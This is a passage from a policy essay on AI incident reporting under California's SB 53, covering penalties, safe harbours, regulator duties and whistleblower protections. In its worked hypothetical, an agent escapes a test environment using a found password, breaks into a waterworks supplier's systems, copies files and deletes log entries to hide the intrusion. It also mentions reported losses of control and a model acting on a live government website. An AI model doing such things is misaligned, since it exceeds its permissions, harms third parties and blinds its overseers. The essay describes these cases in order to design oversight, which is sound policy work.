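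LawAI's amendments don't mention the cap. A maximum based on revenue, as in the EU, would be a much stronger deterrent. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a one-in-300 chance of paying the EU's maximum would outweigh the $5 million cost of a report. In practice the fine would probably be far below the maximum, as DuPont's was, so the chance would have to be higher. A state that wants to keep the $1 million figure could instead count each day of silence as a separate violation, as American chemical law does. At a 10% chance of punishment, silence would then have a higher expected cost than the report after 50 days. But companies that are already late would have even more reason to stay quiet unless the law let them come forward without facing the full penalty.

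Developers would resist, since the low cap on penalties was a late concession to SB 53's opponents. Smaller frontier developers, which can't be fined at all under SB 53, would have the strongest case against a large fixed penalty, but a penalty set as a percentage of revenue would be smaller for them.

### A safe harbour and a regulator that answers

GovAI recommends trial schemes that protect companies that report early and candidly. LawAI cites the aviation schemes and suggests a softer version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat a company that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith.

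In California, a safe harbour would need to bind the attorney general. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control now appears in his complaint against the company. He had subpoenaed OpenAI, but other developers may still conclude that telling the state about losses of control is likely to get them sued.

A reasonable rule would waive civil penalties for the incident itself when a company reports on time, keeps the evidence and fixes the problem. The waiver would not cover deliberate violations or repeated failures of the same safeguard, and victims could still sue. A company that reported late, but before anyone else had told the state, might pay a small fixed sum, as chemical companies did under EPA's amnesty.

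Wei and Heim's review of reporting systems in nine industries suggests that even this may be too much for one system. Some schemes help an industry learn from mistakes, and others hold companies to account. Few try to do both, because learning depends on people admitting mistakes, which is risky for them if they can be held to account. Aviation separates the two by having NASA collect pilots' reports. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to receive reports that would make them look bad, and that agencies without enforcement powers are under less of this pressure.

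California could separate receiving reports from bringing cases without creating an agency. Cal OES already receives the reports and the attorney general brings the cases, but SB 53 allows Cal OES to share reports. The law could stop the attorney general from seeing reports of near misses, or from using them to seek penalties, while leaving reports of actual break-ins available to both offices. A company would then be tempted to describe a break-in as a near miss, so it should lose this protection if its description proves false.

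LawAI's study of SB 53 found it unclear what consequences a report to Cal OES will have. The law could require Cal OES to acknowledge each report within a day, say within 30 days whether it will investigate, and give the company reasons for its decision. A statutory deadline would give Cal OES less discretion than the FDA has to decide when its duty to act begins. The deadline could waste staff time on weak cases, but a two-line answer is enough for most of those.

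Cal OES should also publish how many reports it receives for each trigger, how many investigations it opens, how many decision records it inspects and what penalties follow. SB 53 requires only annual anonymised summaries. Anonymity is hard to preserve with so few frontier developers, because readers will guess which company an incident involved. LawAI proposes that the state publish urgent findings promptly in anonymised form, and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. Those alerts might persuade companies to report, because each would benefit from its rivals' reports.

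### What insiders can say

All these rules depend partly on employees, since a company can still hide an incident that no victim notices. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the government about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks the law, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident. It also protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

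Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief the board every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the employer then bears more of the burden of proof. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with providing a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights at work.

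LawAI's study lists several gaps:

- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- Outside evaluators have none either.
- Nobody knows exactly who counts as a covered employee.
- A danger that might kill 49 people is too small to be a catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.
- The Labor Commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53.

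Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. The governor's panel now wants to extend protection to contractors and former employees.

The narrow list of reportable incidents makes these gaps worse. An employee who told the state about a break-in the company had hidden would have a weak claim to whistleblower protection for exposing unlawful concealment, because the company probably had no duty to report the break-in. If the law made break-ins reportable, any employee who exposed a hidden one would automatically be protected.

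OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. By his account, a manager told him he had been dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

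Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that colleagues who raised concerns could be next. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

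OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduced in full, OpenAI also referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", without describing it. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he is sympathetic to them and had no access to the investigation. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's findings.

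SB 53 may do little to protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. It protects disclosures to the government and to certain people inside the company, but METR is neither. Korbak's internal warnings are more likely to be protected, if he was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the danger met the law's threshold.

The law could extend protection to anyone who gives relevant information to an evaluator whom the developer or the state has engaged to investigate an incident. Developers would reasonably worry about trade secrets, so the evaluator would have to accept a duty of confidentiality, and the protection shouldn't cover material unrelated to the incident. Similarly, Sharma wants the licensed engineers in her proposal to be able to discuss risks with professionals outside their companies.

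The state could also require developers to notify it, with reasons, when they dismiss somebody who has worked on an incident in the previous year. SEC staff used similar notices that companies had lost their auditors to look for missing reports. A notice wouldn't prove retaliation, and it would intrude on ordinary personnel decisions. But it would give an investigator someone to contact and commit the employer to a written reason.

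### One escape under two laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased model's ability to write software. On a Monday, one of its agents finds a password in a shared folder, leaves the test environment and logs in to the systems of a company that makes control equipment for waterworks. It copies some technical files and deletes the log entries recording its login. Nobody is hurt. On Thursday, a contractor notices the gap in the log and tells an engineer, who works out what happened. The developer estimates that a report would cost it $5 million, mainly by delaying the model's release.

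| Question | SB 53 as it stands | The full design |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company owe a report? | Only if the deletion was deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the model is above the computing threshold | Yes, for an autonomous cyberattack, whatever the model's size |
| When is it due? | 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", if this is one | 48 hours after the engineer understands the log, with a fuller report later |
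| What if it decides not to report? | It need not write anything down | It must record the decision, and the state can inspect the record |
| Can the contractor safely go to the state? | No | Yes |
| What can the state do with a report? | Read a short description and pass it to certain officials | Demand the logs, question staff and warn other developers |
| What could silence cost? | At most $1 million, if the state proves a trigger | Up to $60 million, if the limit is 3% of revenue |

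The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that SB 53 does not require it to report the incident. The agent deleted the log entries without being told to, but a single deletion is weak evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. The equipment maker might never learn that somebody has its files.

Under the full design, the company reports on Saturday and avoids a fine for the break-in because it reported on time. Cal OES asks for the logs, tells the equipment maker, and alerts other developers that agents are using passwords left in shared folders. If the company stays silent, the contractor, the engineer, the equipment maker or the inspectors might reveal the break-in. Reporting is cheaper if the company thinks it has more than about an 8% chance of paying the full $60 million.

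The design can still fail. If the contractor had missed the gap in the log, the state would have had to argue that the company's monitoring was unreasonable, which is much harder than proving a break-in. The equipment maker would also have had to notice the theft on its own.

### Objections

Developers might send Cal OES so many reports that it couldn't find the important ones, as happened to some money-laundering authorities. Monthly tables for minor cases would help, as would a fixed category for each report, so that staff could read about cyberattacks before edited files. The catch-all category and near misses would probably produce the most unimportant reports. A company that fears a large fine may report every oddity as a near miss, which is a reason to keep fines for failing to report near misses low and to reserve fines based on a percentage of revenue for hidden break-ins.

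Companies may also object that the duty makes them incriminate themselves. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, though individual employees do, so a named officer could refuse to testify about their own crimes but generally couldn't withhold the company's records. A report could still be used as evidence against the company in a lawsuit. The safe harbour covers the state's penalties, and keeping reports confidential makes them harder for private plaintiffs to find, but those plaintiffs can still demand the underlying logs in court.

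Confidentiality also matters because a good incident report explains how an agent got out and which weakness it used. Wei and Heim note that sharing safety hazards is essential to learning, but that sharing details of security flaws carries risks. An emergency services office full of such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. Developers could send a summary without the technical details and let inspectors read the rest on the company's premises. This would make it harder for inspectors to compare incidents across companies, but a leak would do more harm.

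The threat to leave California is weaker than it sounds. According to the governor's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. The Los Angeles Times reported that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total. A company that moved to Texas would gain little, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws and the EU's duty covers models on its market. OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law.

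However, this money also gives the largest companies a lot of influence. About half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Legislators may fear offending these companies more than the chance of their leaving justifies.

Conflict with federal policy is a more serious problem. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure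 process. The next day three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, but these are voluntary.

A developer could soon face a federal process, three state laws and the EU's duty after a single escape, each with its own form and deadline. California could reduce the burden by accepting a copy of the federal report whenever it contains the same information, but the state can't do much about a federal law that overrides its own. If Congress replaced the state duties with a voluntary scheme, the EU might be the only one of these authorities that could punish an American developer for hiding an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Even that would depend on the courts upholding the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident".
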